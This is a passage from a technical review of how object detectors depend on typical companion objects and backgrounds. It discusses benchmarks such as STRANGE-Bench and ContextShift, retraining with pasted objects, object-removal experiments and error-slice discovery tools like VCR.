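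The detectors' AP appears to cover every annotated object, including the companions. If so, the gap in AP doesn't directly measure how often a detector misses the target. Atypical companions might also belong to classes that are harder to detect, which would lower AP even if the detector ignored context.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the photographs are divided. Gairola and colleagues repeated the comparison with five definitions of a typical companion, from the top half of the ranking to the top tenth, and each time counted an equal share at the bottom as atypical. The table shows the results for a Co-DINO detector with ResNet-50 and standard training, which later serves as the baseline for retraining.

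| Share of companions at each end | Difference in mean NPMI | Typical / atypical photographs | Gap in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 491 / 419 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 614 / 536 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 554 / 490 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 465 / 389 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 300 / 259 | 4.9 |

The gap does not generally widen as the division between typical and atypical gets sharper, although it should if unusual companions caused most of the gap. It is large at 50% and 20% and roughly half as large at the other three settings. The gap varies in much the same way for seven other versions of the detector, trained with different kinds of image alteration, so the variation probably comes from which photographs fall into each set. The main results use the 20% division, which Gairola and colleagues preferred because it keeps the most classes. This division also produced the largest gap, or came within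 0.1 points of it, for all eight versions.

The gap was positive in all 40 combinations of detector version and division. This is good evidence that detectors do worse on the atypical photographs, but 9.2 points is not a reliable estimate of how much the companions matter.

### Generated scenes with companions that never co-occur

Photographs can't cover the most unusual combinations of objects. About 15% of pairs of COCO classes never appear together in the training photographs, and 49% never do in the much smaller validation set. Gairola and colleagues therefore built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated scenes. Each scene shows a target object with up to five companions, either all typical or all atypical. In a separate group, the companions in most cases never appear with the target or with each other in COCO's training photographs.

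To make a scene, a program picks the classes and a language model writes a caption describing where each object should be. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, turns the caption into a picture, and a segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the objects. Further checks remove scenes with missing or unrequested objects, although some unrequested objects remain in regions that the scoring ignores. The benchmark includes 44.6% of the generated scenes.

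This gives much better control than sorting photographs does. Typical and atypical scenes contain equal numbers of requested objects, and when the scenes include companions, the median object size in the two groups differs by less than 0.7% of the image area. The table gives the AP of the baseline Co-DINO detector. For scenes without companions, it compares an ordinary background with an unusual one.

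| Companions | Typical | Atypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 79.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 8.2 |
| Average | 88.2 | 81.9 | 6.3 |

Most of the loss appears when a second unusual companion object is added to the scene, and further ones add almost no loss. It isn't clear why. Grounding DINO shows a similar jump but a smaller average gap of 2.4 points. Its scores may overstate its performance, because Gairola and colleagues also used it to reject scenes in which it detected an unrequested object. This would have removed some of the scenes in which it made false detections.

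Generated objects might look wrong when the combination is unusual. To test this, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list every kind of object they could identify in 200 scenes from an earlier version of the benchmark. Half of the scenes showed the target alone against an ordinary background, and half showed it with objects from the never-co-occurring group. People named the target in 98.3% of the scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of those where it appeared with other objects. For a DINOv3 classifier fine-tuned on COCO, recall of the target fell from 98% to 67%.

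The objects were therefore recognisable, at least to people. The strange scenes also contained more objects, but that probably explains little of the classifier's drop. In the final benchmark, adding one or two objects that typically appear with the target lowered the classifier's score by at most about 2 points. There is no matching recall figure for detectors, but Co-DINO's AP was 7.5 points lower on the never-co-occurring group than on targets alone against an ordinary background, which suggests a real effect, though much smaller than the classifier's drop.

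### Model size and training data

Larger models depended less on typical companion objects but were still affected by them. On the generated scenes, the gap was 16.5 points for the smallest version of OpenCLIP, a vision-language model, and 11.0 points for the largest version trained on the same data. It was 28.1 points for a small DINOv3 network and 19.8 points for a large one.

More pretraining data did not narrow the gap. Among models of similar size, the gap was 10.8 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. Over three generations of DINO, it rose from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9 points as the training sets grew from about a million images to 1.7 billion. The training method also changed between generations, so data may not be the only reason.

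This fits the earlier argument that more data from a similar source leaves a correlation in place. However, these models are classifiers and vision-language models, and there is less evidence for detectors. On photographs, Co-DINO had a smaller gap with Swin-L than with ResNet-50, but the Swin-L version still had a gap of 5.7 points when it was trained on Objects365, a larger detection dataset, before COCO.

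The good result on COCO-O came from a DINOv3 network many times larger than the one in the human comparison, and the tasks were different. The two findings are therefore compatible, and a model that performs well on sketches and cartoons could still depend on the things that usually appear with an object.

### Retraining with unusual companions

If a detector learned to depend on typical companions, training it with unusual ones should weaken that dependence. One existing technique, Simple Copy-Paste, takes objects from one training image and pastes them onto another. XPaste also pastes generated objects. Gairola and colleagues added a rule, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), for choosing what to paste. The probability of pasting an object of class j into an image whose largest object is of class a is proportional to

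exp[3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2]

A class with an NPMI of −0.3 is then about 2.9 times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.3. For pairs that never co-occur, the rule replaces the fraction with 1, which makes the class about ten times as likely to be pasted as the one at 0.3.

The rule applies only in the last part of training, which also adds 7,805 generated scenes containing objects that don't usually appear together. For detectors, AAS pastes objects onto these generated scenes, not onto the COCO photographs. Gairola and colleagues then averaged the resulting network's weights with those of the same detector trained with ordinary pasting. The results for Co-DINO with ResNet-50 are below.

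| Training | COCO typical | COCO atypical | COCO gap | Generated typical | Generated atypical | Generated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 6.3 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 3.9 |
| XPaste | 52.0 | 43.0 | 9.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 1.7 |
| Simple Copy-Paste + AAS | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 2.1 |
| XPaste + AAS | 52.1 | 43.3 | 8.8 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 1.0 |

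On the generated scenes, XPaste with AAS cut the gap from 6.3 points to 1.0. Most of the improvement came from pasting, since XPaste alone cut the gap to 1.7. This makes sense, because pasting objects without regard to the scene already puts many of them in unusual surroundings. The last 0.7 points can't be attributed to the sampling rule alone, because that stage also added the generated scenes and averaged the weights.

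Familiarity with generated images is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Simple Copy-Paste uses only real objects and still cut the gap between typical and atypical scenes to 3.9 points. XPaste with AAS raised the score by 8.8 points on atypical scenes but only 3.5 on typical ones, whereas familiarity should have helped on both. The improvement also didn't depend on the added scenes containing the tested classes, because the gap fell from 7.3 to 0.9 points on scenes made up entirely of other classes.

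On photographs, the same training reduced the gap only from 9.2 to 8.8, and it did so by lowering both scores. The score on atypical photographs fell from 44.0 to 43.3. Simple Copy-Paste with AAS raised the atypical score by 1.5 points and reduced the gap to 8.5. The Co-DINO figures come from single training runs, and repeated runs of other models varied by up to about half a point, so a change of 0.4 may be due to chance.

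The improvement looks somewhat larger when the same photographs are sorted by NPMI values from Objects365, though most of the gap remains. The baseline gap is then 8.1 points, and the two AAS detectors have gaps of 6.3 (Simple Copy-Paste) and 7.1 (XPaste).

### Confounding or poor transfer

One explanation is that something other than companion objects causes much of the gap on photographs. Photographs in the atypical set may contain smaller objects, more clutter or more partly hidden objects, and the sorting does not control for these differences. Retraining could then remove the detector's dependence on companion objects but leave most of the gap.

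The imbalance in object size would have to be fairly large to explain the gap in recall. Suppose a detector finds 90% of large objects and 50% of small ones, regardless of what is next to them. For recall to be 9 points lower in the atypical set, the share of small objects there would have to be about 23 percentage points higher. A smaller imbalance could be enough if clutter and obstruction caused part of the gap.

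Such uncontrolled features can also matter in studies of social bias. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of photographs that researchers use to compare how vision-language models treat men and women. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture. It was right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing photographs of men and women in these collections therefore also means comparing different sets of objects.

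Hirota and colleagues then altered the photographs without changing the person's apparent gender and measured the bias again. For question-answering models, the bias score was the difference between men and women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Masking 10% of the objects changed this score by an average of 20% for one model, LLaVA-OneVision. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one collection. The largest shifts were 175% for question-answering models and 43% for versions of CLIP. They scored CLIP by the balance of men and women among the images it retrieved for a neutral description.

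These percentages can make a small change look dramatic, since a difference that grows from 2 percentage points to 5 has changed by 150%. Masked and blurred pictures are also unlike the pictures a model was trained on, so a shift in the score doesn't prove that objects or backgrounds caused the original difference. But changes in lighting, which was only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, usually moved the score by less than 10%. This suggests that editing the pictures wasn't enough by itself to cause the larger shifts.

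The comparison of typical and atypical photographs in COCO could have the same problem as the gender benchmarks, with size and clutter in place of objects. The lack of a trend across the five divisions suggests this, as does a larger comparison on Objects365, with about 4,300 photographs in each set. The baseline Co-DINO gap on Objects365 was 2.4 points when Gairola and colleagues sorted the photographs by COCO's NPMI values, and 4.6 when they used Objects365's own. Scores on Objects365 are lower overall, which leaves less room for a gap, but both gaps are still much smaller than the 9.2 points on COCO.

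The other explanation is that the companions do cause much of the gap on photographs, but what the detector learned from retraining doesn't carry over to photographs. The captions for the generated scenes specify a simple picture with every object fully visible, and a scene is kept only if SAM 3 finds all the requested objects. The baseline detector's AP is 88 on the typical generated scenes, compared with 53 on the typical photographs.

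In the boat calculation, context made little difference to the detection of a clear boat but determined whether the detector found a faint one. Retraining may similarly have taught the detector to recognise clear objects regardless of which other objects are nearby, while it still detects small or half-hidden objects by relying on the objects that usually appear with them. Pasting objects at random positions may not prepare it for those cases.

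STRANGE-Bench includes a limited test of this idea. One group of scenes has a single companion and a target whose box covers at most 4% of the image. The baseline gap for this group was 2.2 points, no larger than the 3.5 points for ordinary scenes with one companion. But a square box covering 4% of these images is about 205 pixels on each side, which is still easy to see, so the test provides little evidence about faint objects.

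The retraining result fits both explanations. The evidence from the five divisions and from Objects365 makes it likely that the choice of photographs inflates the 9.2-point gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain in a fair comparison.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The easiest test is to apply Hirota and colleagues' first step to the photographs themselves. A simple classifier would use the size of the target, the number of objects and how much they overlap to try to predict whether a photograph belongs to the typical or the atypical set. If it does better than chance, the two sets aren't properly matched.

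Researchers could then compare miss rates for the same class among targets of similar size, visibility and clutter. If the gap nearly disappears, those three factors explain most of it, but if it remains, the accompanying objects are a more likely cause. COCO's 389 atypical photographs are too few to divide this finely, but the Objects365 sets might be large enough.

If poor transfer explains the remaining gap on photographs, the retrained detector's gap should reappear in generated scenes that have small, partly hidden targets in clutter and differ only in the targets' companions. If the gap in these scenes stays near 1 point, the detector can handle unusual companions even when the target is hard to see, and the remaining gap on photographs probably has another source.

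The most direct test is to replace the object next to the target in a photograph without changing the target's pixels, so that the target's size, pose and visibility stay the same. If the baseline detector misses a cow beside a clock but finds it when a bird replaces the clock, the change of neighboring object caused the different result, provided the edit itself did not disturb the detector.

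## Experiments that change the surroundings of an unchanged object

Copying an object's pixels into new surroundings keeps the object itself the same, which sorting photographs can't do. If a detector then misses an object that it found before, something about the edit caused the miss. Over many objects, the average effect is

effect = share missed in the new surroundings − share missed in the original ones

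Each object is compared with itself, so differences between objects cancel out.

But as in the Mask Pooling experiment, pasting changes more than the surroundings. The pasted object has no shadow, may keep a fringe of its old background, and may be too large for the scene. These flaws might cause a detector to fail in any surroundings. This kind of experiment therefore needs a control that edits the object in the same way but places it in surroundings like its original ones.

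Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, ran something close to this control. They kept the objects in 1,127 COCO photographs and used an image generator to replace the backgrounds. One version followed a caption of the original photograph, so a dog on a beach should have stayed on a beach. Others had arbitrary colours or textures. The table gives results for DETR, a transformer-based detector. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over several IoU cut-offs.

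| Background | AP × 100 | Average recall × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 81 |
| Repainted from the photograph's own caption | 53 | 76 |
| Colours | 52 | 73 |
| Textures | 52 | 71 |

Repainting the surroundings as a similar scene accounted for 12 of the 13 points of AP lost, so strange surroundings can explain very little of that loss. It accounted for 5 of the 8 to 10 points of recall lost. AP may have fallen more because the generator sometimes added unlabelled objects, and a correct box on one of these counts as a false positive. The control is only rough, since a short caption leaves out most of a scene.

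### Inserting and removing objects

In the best-known early experiment, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018, *The Elephant in the Room*) pasted an elephant into many positions in an otherwise unchanged photograph of a living room. The detector, a Faster R-CNN, often missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the detections of other objects. With the elephant in some positions, the detector no longer found a cup or a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

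To measure such effects, they moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes on the original objects before and after. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5. In total, 20.6% of positions were affected, but only 4.5% were when the pasted object covered none of the original ones. Obstruction therefore caused most, but not all, of the effect.

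Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar errors when they copied an object to another place in its own photograph. An unfamiliar pair of object classes can't explain these errors, but the abrupt edges of the pasted piece might, and the researchers list them among the possible causes.

Another experiment changed the pixels around a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 had labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the bounding box left the label unchanged, but also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside it changed the label to "cat". Then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed the label to "dog". This is one image, and black or noisy surroundings are themselves unfamiliar, but the cat's pixels were the same throughout.

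Nemes and Jordan (2018) removed objects from 5,000 COCO photographs by painting every object of one class grey, and repeated this for all 80 classes in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*. Detection of most classes hardly depended on any other class. With people painted grey, Faster R-CNN kept 98% of its AP for fire hydrants and aeroplanes, but only 35% for snowboards and 49% for toothbrushes. An early YOLO detector kept 60% for snowboards and 22% for toothbrushes. For both detectors, painting people grey harmed toothbrush detection more than painting the toothbrushes grey.

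That last result is less surprising given that a grey toothbrush keeps its outline. The comparison between classes also has a problem. A person usually touches the snowboard or toothbrush, so the grey patch borders the object and alters the features at its edge, while most fire hydrants stand clear of people. Some of the loss may therefore come from the patch touching the object rather than from the person's absence.

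*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) removed objects more cleanly, using a network to fill the hole with plausible background. It tested image classifiers and segmentation models (which label every pixel), not detectors. In one photograph of a desk, the classifier's score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard removed, but 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed. Across all classes, in 34% of cases the classifier gave an object's class a higher score in the copy without that object than in at least one copy that still contained it. For computer mice this happened in more than 90% of cases, even though the classifier's AP for mice was 0.88.

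Removing cars noticeably changed how the segmentation model labelled roads in 21% of images and sidewalks in 22%. Removing most other objects had little effect on other classes. Shetty and colleagues argue that flaws in the filled-in patches would have had widespread effects, so the cars themselves must matter. This is reasonable, but cars stand on roads, so the model has to recognise road within the patch, and flaws there could still change its road labels.

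On unedited photographs, the model's overlap with the correct sidewalk area was 0.67 when cars were present and 0.40 when they were absent. After training on images with objects removed, the overlap was 0.65 with cars and 0.46 without. Photographs without cars may be harder for other reasons, but the retraining helped only on those, which suggests that dependence on cars had caused part of the gap.

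### Five detectors on new backgrounds

The most thorough experiment on detectors is ContextShift, a benchmark in which Zlotnikov and colleagues put COCO objects on other natural backgrounds. For the main test, they took 1,079 photographs with a single labelled object and pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds from Places365, a set of about 1.8 million scene images. The backgrounds ranged from low to high NPMI with the object's class. To hide the pasting, they trimmed and softened the object's edge, adjusted its brightness by up to 15% and blurred it slightly. The table compares the results at a threshold of 0.25 with those on the original photographs.

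| Detector | Share of AP kept | Missed objects | False alarms | All accepted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26M | 93% | +159% | −48% | −36% |

Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern prediction suppression, meaning that the detectors lose boxes instead of producing wrong ones. The rise in misses supports this, but the fall in false alarms adds little further support. The researchers chose backgrounds that contained no detectable objects, whereas ordinary photographs contain many things a detector can mistake for something else. Plain-coloured backgrounds, tested on a larger set of photographs, cut false alarms by an average of 41%, close to the 47% average here. Emptier backgrounds therefore probably explain much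 of the drop in false alarms, and so in the total number of boxes.

The percentage rise in misses depends on how many objects the detectors missed to begin with. An object alone in a photograph tends to be easy to detect. A second test tracked one randomly chosen object in each of 4,952 photographs, most of which contained several objects, and misses rose by 24% to 72%. The two tests could still reflect the same number of extra misses per 100 objects. If a detector misses 6 of 100 easy objects and 40 of 100 hard ones, then 9 more misses in each group are a rise of 150% for the easy objects and 23% for the hard ones.

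The main test's averages may also describe a typical background poorly, because Zlotnikov and colleagues averaged along the NPMI scale, which weights each stretch by its length, however few backgrounds fall within it. In their analysis of candidates, the most compatible fifth of the pairs takes up about 60% of the scale, from 0.04 to 0.74. The main test may have a similarly uneven distribution.

### Whether pasting explains the misses

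Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the main test with five levels of blending, from raw copy-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The number of misses changed with the blending, but its relationship with NPMI stayed much the same, so hard edges are an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Blending does not add missing shadows or correct an object's scale, however, so this test cannot rule out those explanations.

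Another of their checks is more informative, though they ran it for a different purpose. They replaced NPMI with two other ways of ranking backgrounds. The first ranked them by how similarly the phrases naming the object and the scene are spelled, which has nothing to do with how either looks. Misses still rose by between 40% and 126%. The second ranked them by how often the object and the scene appear together in COCO's captions. With these backgrounds, the change in misses ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs.

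The objects were cut out and pasted in the same way both times. Pasting therefore seems to cause few misses when the object is placed in a common setting, and most of the extra misses in other settings are probably due to the surroundings. The captions may also have led to plainer scenes, so a better control would be to paste each object into another photograph of the same kind of place, with similar clutter.

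### Missing candidates or low scores

Zlotnikov and colleagues separated missing candidates from low-scoring ones by counting an object as having a candidate if any box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and scored at least 0.01. They divided the object-background pairs into fifths by NPMI and averaged the results over the five detectors.

| NPMI of object and background | Objects with a candidate | Mean score of candidates |
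|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

They conclude that unsuitable surroundings mostly stop the detector from forming a candidate and hardly affect its confidence. The figures fit that, but they would also fit a collapse in confidence among faint objects, because the mean score covers only objects that have a candidate in both versions. Suppose 80 clear objects score 0.9 and 20 faint ones score 0.3, and the new background lowers the faint ones to 0.005. All 20 then count as having no candidate, and the mean score of the remaining 80 stays at 0.9.

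The distinction matters more for understanding the detector than for using it. When Zlotnikov and colleagues gradually lowered the acceptance threshold, they recovered some of the missed objects, but a substantial gap remained even with the threshold close to zero. A threshold that low produces too many false alarms for practical use.

### The peak at intermediate compatibility

The boat calculation implies that detection should keep improving as the surroundings become more typical of the object. In ContextShift, however, detection was best when the surroundings were moderately typical and got worse when they were most typical. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the detector associates a very familiar type of scene with a particular lighting, scale and arrangement, which a pasted object does not match.

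The choice of backgrounds could also be responsible. A scene type has a high NPMI with books because its pictures usually contain books, but the experimenters used only pictures without detectable objects, so a library background would have to be an unusual one with no visible books. The mix of classes may also change as NPMI rises, since only some classes are so closely tied to a scene type.

To check that editing hadn't created the pattern, they sorted 36,335 objects in unedited COCO photographs by the NPMI between the object's class and the type of scene. The detectors again did best on the middle fifth. Compared with that group, they missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth. Pasting alone therefore doesn't explain the peak. But unlike in the experiment, the objects differ from group to group. A car in a photograph of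 a kitchen, for example, may be harder to detect because it is small and outside the window.

### Moving, turning and resizing the object

Zlotnikov and colleagues also altered the object within its own photograph and filled in the gap this left. They treat these edits as changes of context because the object no longer fits the scene in the same way. Across the five detectors, rotating the object increased misses by an average of 94%, and shrinking it increased them by an average of 106%.

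Rotating and shrinking both change the object itself. A rotated cow is in a pose that the training images rarely showed, and a shrunken one has fewer pixels. Enlarging an object also disturbs its relation to the scene, yet it reduced misses by 9%, so the object's size probably matters more than its fit with the scene. Moving the object sideways or up and down is the fairest of these tests because it doesn't change the object's appearance or size. This increased misses by an average of 16%, with almost no change for YOLO26M and a 41% rise for Faster R-CNN.

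### Retraining on altered images

To make YOLO26M less dependent on context, Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained it on COCO plus about 11,000 altered images, which made up roughly 9% of the training set. For five versions, the altered images had new natural backgrounds or objects that were shrunk, enlarged, rotated or moved. On 990 unaltered photographs, these versions missed between 96 and 111 objects, 8.9% to 21.1% fewer than the roughly 122 missed by a detector retrained on COCO alone.

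These detectors also output 22% to 36% more boxes, and it is unclear how many of the extra boxes were false alarms. The reported AP rose, but for every version, AP and the number of misses per photograph add up to exactly 1. The test therefore seems to have followed one object per photograph and used "AP" to mean the share of those objects found. In that case, the detector trained on new backgrounds output at least 0.32 more boxes per photograph, but found only 0.02 more test objects per photograph. The other extra boxes may or may not be correct boxes on other objects.

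It is also doubtful that the improvement came from separating objects from their usual surroundings. Adding images with noise as the background reduced misses by 22%, more than any of the five. In a harder test on new backgrounds, the detector trained on such backgrounds kept 39% of its AP, compared with 35% for the one trained on COCO alone. Zlotnikov and colleagues report that this training also improved performance on other kinds of alteration by 11.3 percentage points, but they compare an average over four tests with the baseline's average over five. On the same four tests, the gain is 0.7 points.

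### A detector that barely depended on its background

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, found much less dependence on the surroundings in a YOLOv9 detector they had trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. They cut the seals out of 44 photographs and placed the seals from each one on 15 generated backgrounds. The detector lost its detections in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%).

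More than two thirds of those failures were on beaches, rocks and winter scenes, where sand, stones or snow sometimes obscured the seals. The detector almost never missed seals in offices and cities. It evidently had more trouble with backgrounds that resemble a seal's outline or texture than with unlikely ones.

The training images may explain this. Drone photographs of a glacial bay show ice and water whether or not seals are present, so the background is little help in locating a seal. In the terms of the boat calculation, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so using it would do little to improve detection.

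The test was also lenient. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used only photographs in which the detector had already found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40, which left out the faint seals that context would help most. The detector also labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals on some backgrounds. These false alarms could have hidden some misses if a composite passed whenever any box remained, as in their separate test of removing seals.

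### The case for keeping context

Ignoring context makes a detector less accurate on ordinary photographs, as the boat calculation showed. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, pasted extra objects at random positions in a detector's training images. This did not improve its accuracy on ordinary test photographs, however they blended the edges. Accuracy improved when they used a second network to select positions where an object of that class was likely to be, particularly when there were few labelled images.

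Dvornik and colleagues also warn that a detector trained on pasted objects can learn to recognise the traces of pasting. One remedy is to vary the blending. Another is to paste in irrelevant objects, so that a pasted edge no longer indicates a target. The same risk affects any test in which both the training and test images are composites, including the ContextShift test that found a small gain on new backgrounds.

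In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) tried to let classifiers and vision-language models benefit from context without depending on it. A general-purpose detector first finds likely objects of any class. The classifier then labels both the whole image and a crop around each object. The method uses the answer with the higher confidence, after weighting confidence by how clearly the region looks like an object. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, without retraining.

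| Test images | Whole image | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary photographs | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet, backgrounds closely tied to the class | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet, unusual backgrounds and angles | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |

Cropping improved accuracy where the background was unusual but reduced it where the background was informative. Combining crops with whole images came close to the better of the two methods in each row. The background helps identify fungi, for example, because many species grow in particular habitats. A classifier retrained on crops identified 45.0% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for one that used whole images and 48.2% for the two combined.

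Some of these differences have causes other than context. Cropping also enlarges the object, as in the camera-trap study. On ObjectNet, simply cropping to the centre of the image produced most of the gain, raising accuracy to 37.5%. On Hard ImageNet, Janouskova and colleagues attribute the loss to crops that missed the right object.

Keeping context still lowers accuracy when the context is systematically misleading. In Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog images, each breed appears against one type of background in training and another in testing. Accuracy was 37.9% with whole images, 94.3% with crops and 83.0% with both.

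A detector could combine two scores for each candidate in a similar way, one from the object alone and one that includes its surroundings. This would help when a boat has a low-scoring candidate, but not when it has no candidate at all.

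## Searching for concepts associated with detection errors

An experiment that changes an object's surroundings can only test the changes that somebody thought of making. Water is an obvious suspect for boats, but a detector may also fail around things that nobody would think to paste beside an object. Error-slice discovery is an automated search for such suspects. An error slice is a subset of the data that a person can describe and on which the model does clearly worse than average. *Domino* (2022), a method for image classifiers, compares the slice with everything outside it:

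average performance inside the slice < average performance outside it − ε

The user chooses the margin ε. The condition is easy to satisfy. For example, the set of all misclassified images satisfies it, but we learn nothing new from it. The hard part is finding a slice with a useful description.

Domino clusters images by their errors and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar images have similar numbers. It then searches for words that describe each cluster. This suits classifiers, but a detector may miss one of ten cars in a street photograph, and an embedding of the whole photograph doesn't separate that car from the other nine.

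### From image segments to error slices

Xu and colleagues built Visual Concept Reviewer (VCR) specifically for detectors. The earlier examples of cars beside poles and boats under clouds came from this tool. VCR first divides every image into segments with SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model from Meta, and discards segments that cover less than 1% of the image. MaskCLIP, a second network, then computes an embedding for each remaining segment. Finally, K-means groups the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, 500 by default, and each cluster counts as one concept.

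VCR can name each cluster with the word whose embedding is closest to the cluster, and users can rename or merge clusters. The automatic names are rough. One cluster labelled as a blue colour contains advertising banners and portable toilets, and another contains sky and sea.

Next, VCR builds a table in which each row is an annotated box paired with the detector's box. Each column is a concept, and each cell holds the number of segments of that concept that overlap the pair. Further columns record the size, shape and position of the box, how crowded it is, and facts such as the time of day. A simplified table for four cars might look like this:

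| Car | IoU | Pole segments | Road segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The mean IoU is 0.70. Cars with a pole average 0.55, a divergence of −0.15, and the one car with a pole and no road has a divergence of −0.30. VCR ranks slices by divergence, so the slice of cars with a pole and no road ranked first for cars in the practitioners' sessions.

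To include nearby things, VCR adds a fixed margin around each box, for example 50 pixels, which covers more real distance around a distant car than a close one. A car seen from behind is about 1.8 metres wide, so 50 pixels corresponds to about 20 centimetres at the car's distance if the car is 400 pixels wide in the image, and more than 2 metres if it is 40 pixels wide. A pole one metre to the side therefore counts as near the distant car but not the close one. Distant cars are also harder to detect, so the margin alone could create a misleading association between poles and misses. The rule that discards small segments partly counteracts this, because it removes many distant poles.

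VCR searches the table with Apriori, an algorithm for finding items that often occur together. It drops concepts that accompany fewer than 10 boxes (the default threshold), pairs up the rest, drops the rare pairs, and extends the surviving pairs to combinations of three. This saves time because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts.

A missing concept can also lead to errors, for example when a detector recognises a car only if its wheels are visible. But most concepts are missing from most boxes, so an unrestricted search would produce many slices such as "sea and no carrot", which is nearly the same as "sea". VCR therefore allows only one absence per combination, and only if it changes the group of boxes enough. It also removes any slice that largely overlaps with one where the detector does worse. With these limits, it searched 200 concepts in under 10 seconds, while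 one existing tool took over an hour to search 75.

### Planted errors and practitioners' judgements

Few datasets list a detector's real weaknesses, so Xu and colleagues created 1,713 test settings with artificial weaknesses. They used 780 groups of objects from COCO, 613 from Visual Genome (also everyday photographs) and 320 from BDD100K (driving scenes). In each setting, they shifted the detector's boxes for one group until their IoU was around 0.4, just below the usual cut-off, then checked whether VCR found the group.

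The score was precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's top ten objects that belong to the planted group. Each method was scored on its best slice among the first ten.

| What defined the group | Settings, all datasets | VCR's precision at 10 on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 604 | 0.41 |
| Shape of the box | 364 | 0.74 |
| Size of the box | 368 | 0.77 |
| Surroundings or conditions | 377 | 0.79 |

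For colour, shape and size together, VCR scored higher than Domino by 0.24 on COCO, 0.21 on Visual Genome and 0.29 on BDD100K. Much of this gain comes from VCR's columns for box size and shape, which Domino lacks. For groups defined by surroundings or conditions, such as people next to water, the gains were 0.01, 0.10 and 0.17.

The scoring may also have favoured VCR. VCR's top ten objects were those with the largest errors, whereas Domino's were those that fitted the slice best. If a broad slice of 100 objects contains 10 from the planted group, and those 10 have the largest errors, the slice scores a perfect 1.0 even though the other 90 objects are from outside the group. A broad slice would not always score this well, because the detector's own mistakes can also rank in the top ten.

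These tests also leave out confounding. The researchers created the errors by shifting the boxes in the group, so no hidden factor caused them. A high score shows that VCR can recover a group with many errors, but not that it can identify which feature of a real group is responsible for the errors.

In the study with six practitioners, the participants made that judgement themselves. Each session lasted 45 minutes, including 20 for free exploration. Besides the cars and boats, the practitioners found that the detector did badly on chairs pictured with a baby but no dining table, and on books pictured with a bookshelf. They concluded from the images that the babies blocked the view of the chairs and that the detector had trouble separating one book from the next. They sometimes found it hard to interpret slices defined by a missing concept, such as chairs with no wall.

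Xu and colleagues warn that these searches find concepts that co-occur with errors, and that experts must check the results. A correlate can still be useful. Sorting by clouds grouped many of the missed boats together, which helped the practitioners spot the real problems.

### Generating hypotheses and testing for a trend

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Apple first titled *SliceLens*, uses whole sentences to describe possible errors, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck", that a list of concepts can't easily express. A large language model receives a description of the detection task and proposes ways the detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". To find problems specific to the dataset, a vision-language model also describes regions in a sample of images, and the language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into further hypotheses.

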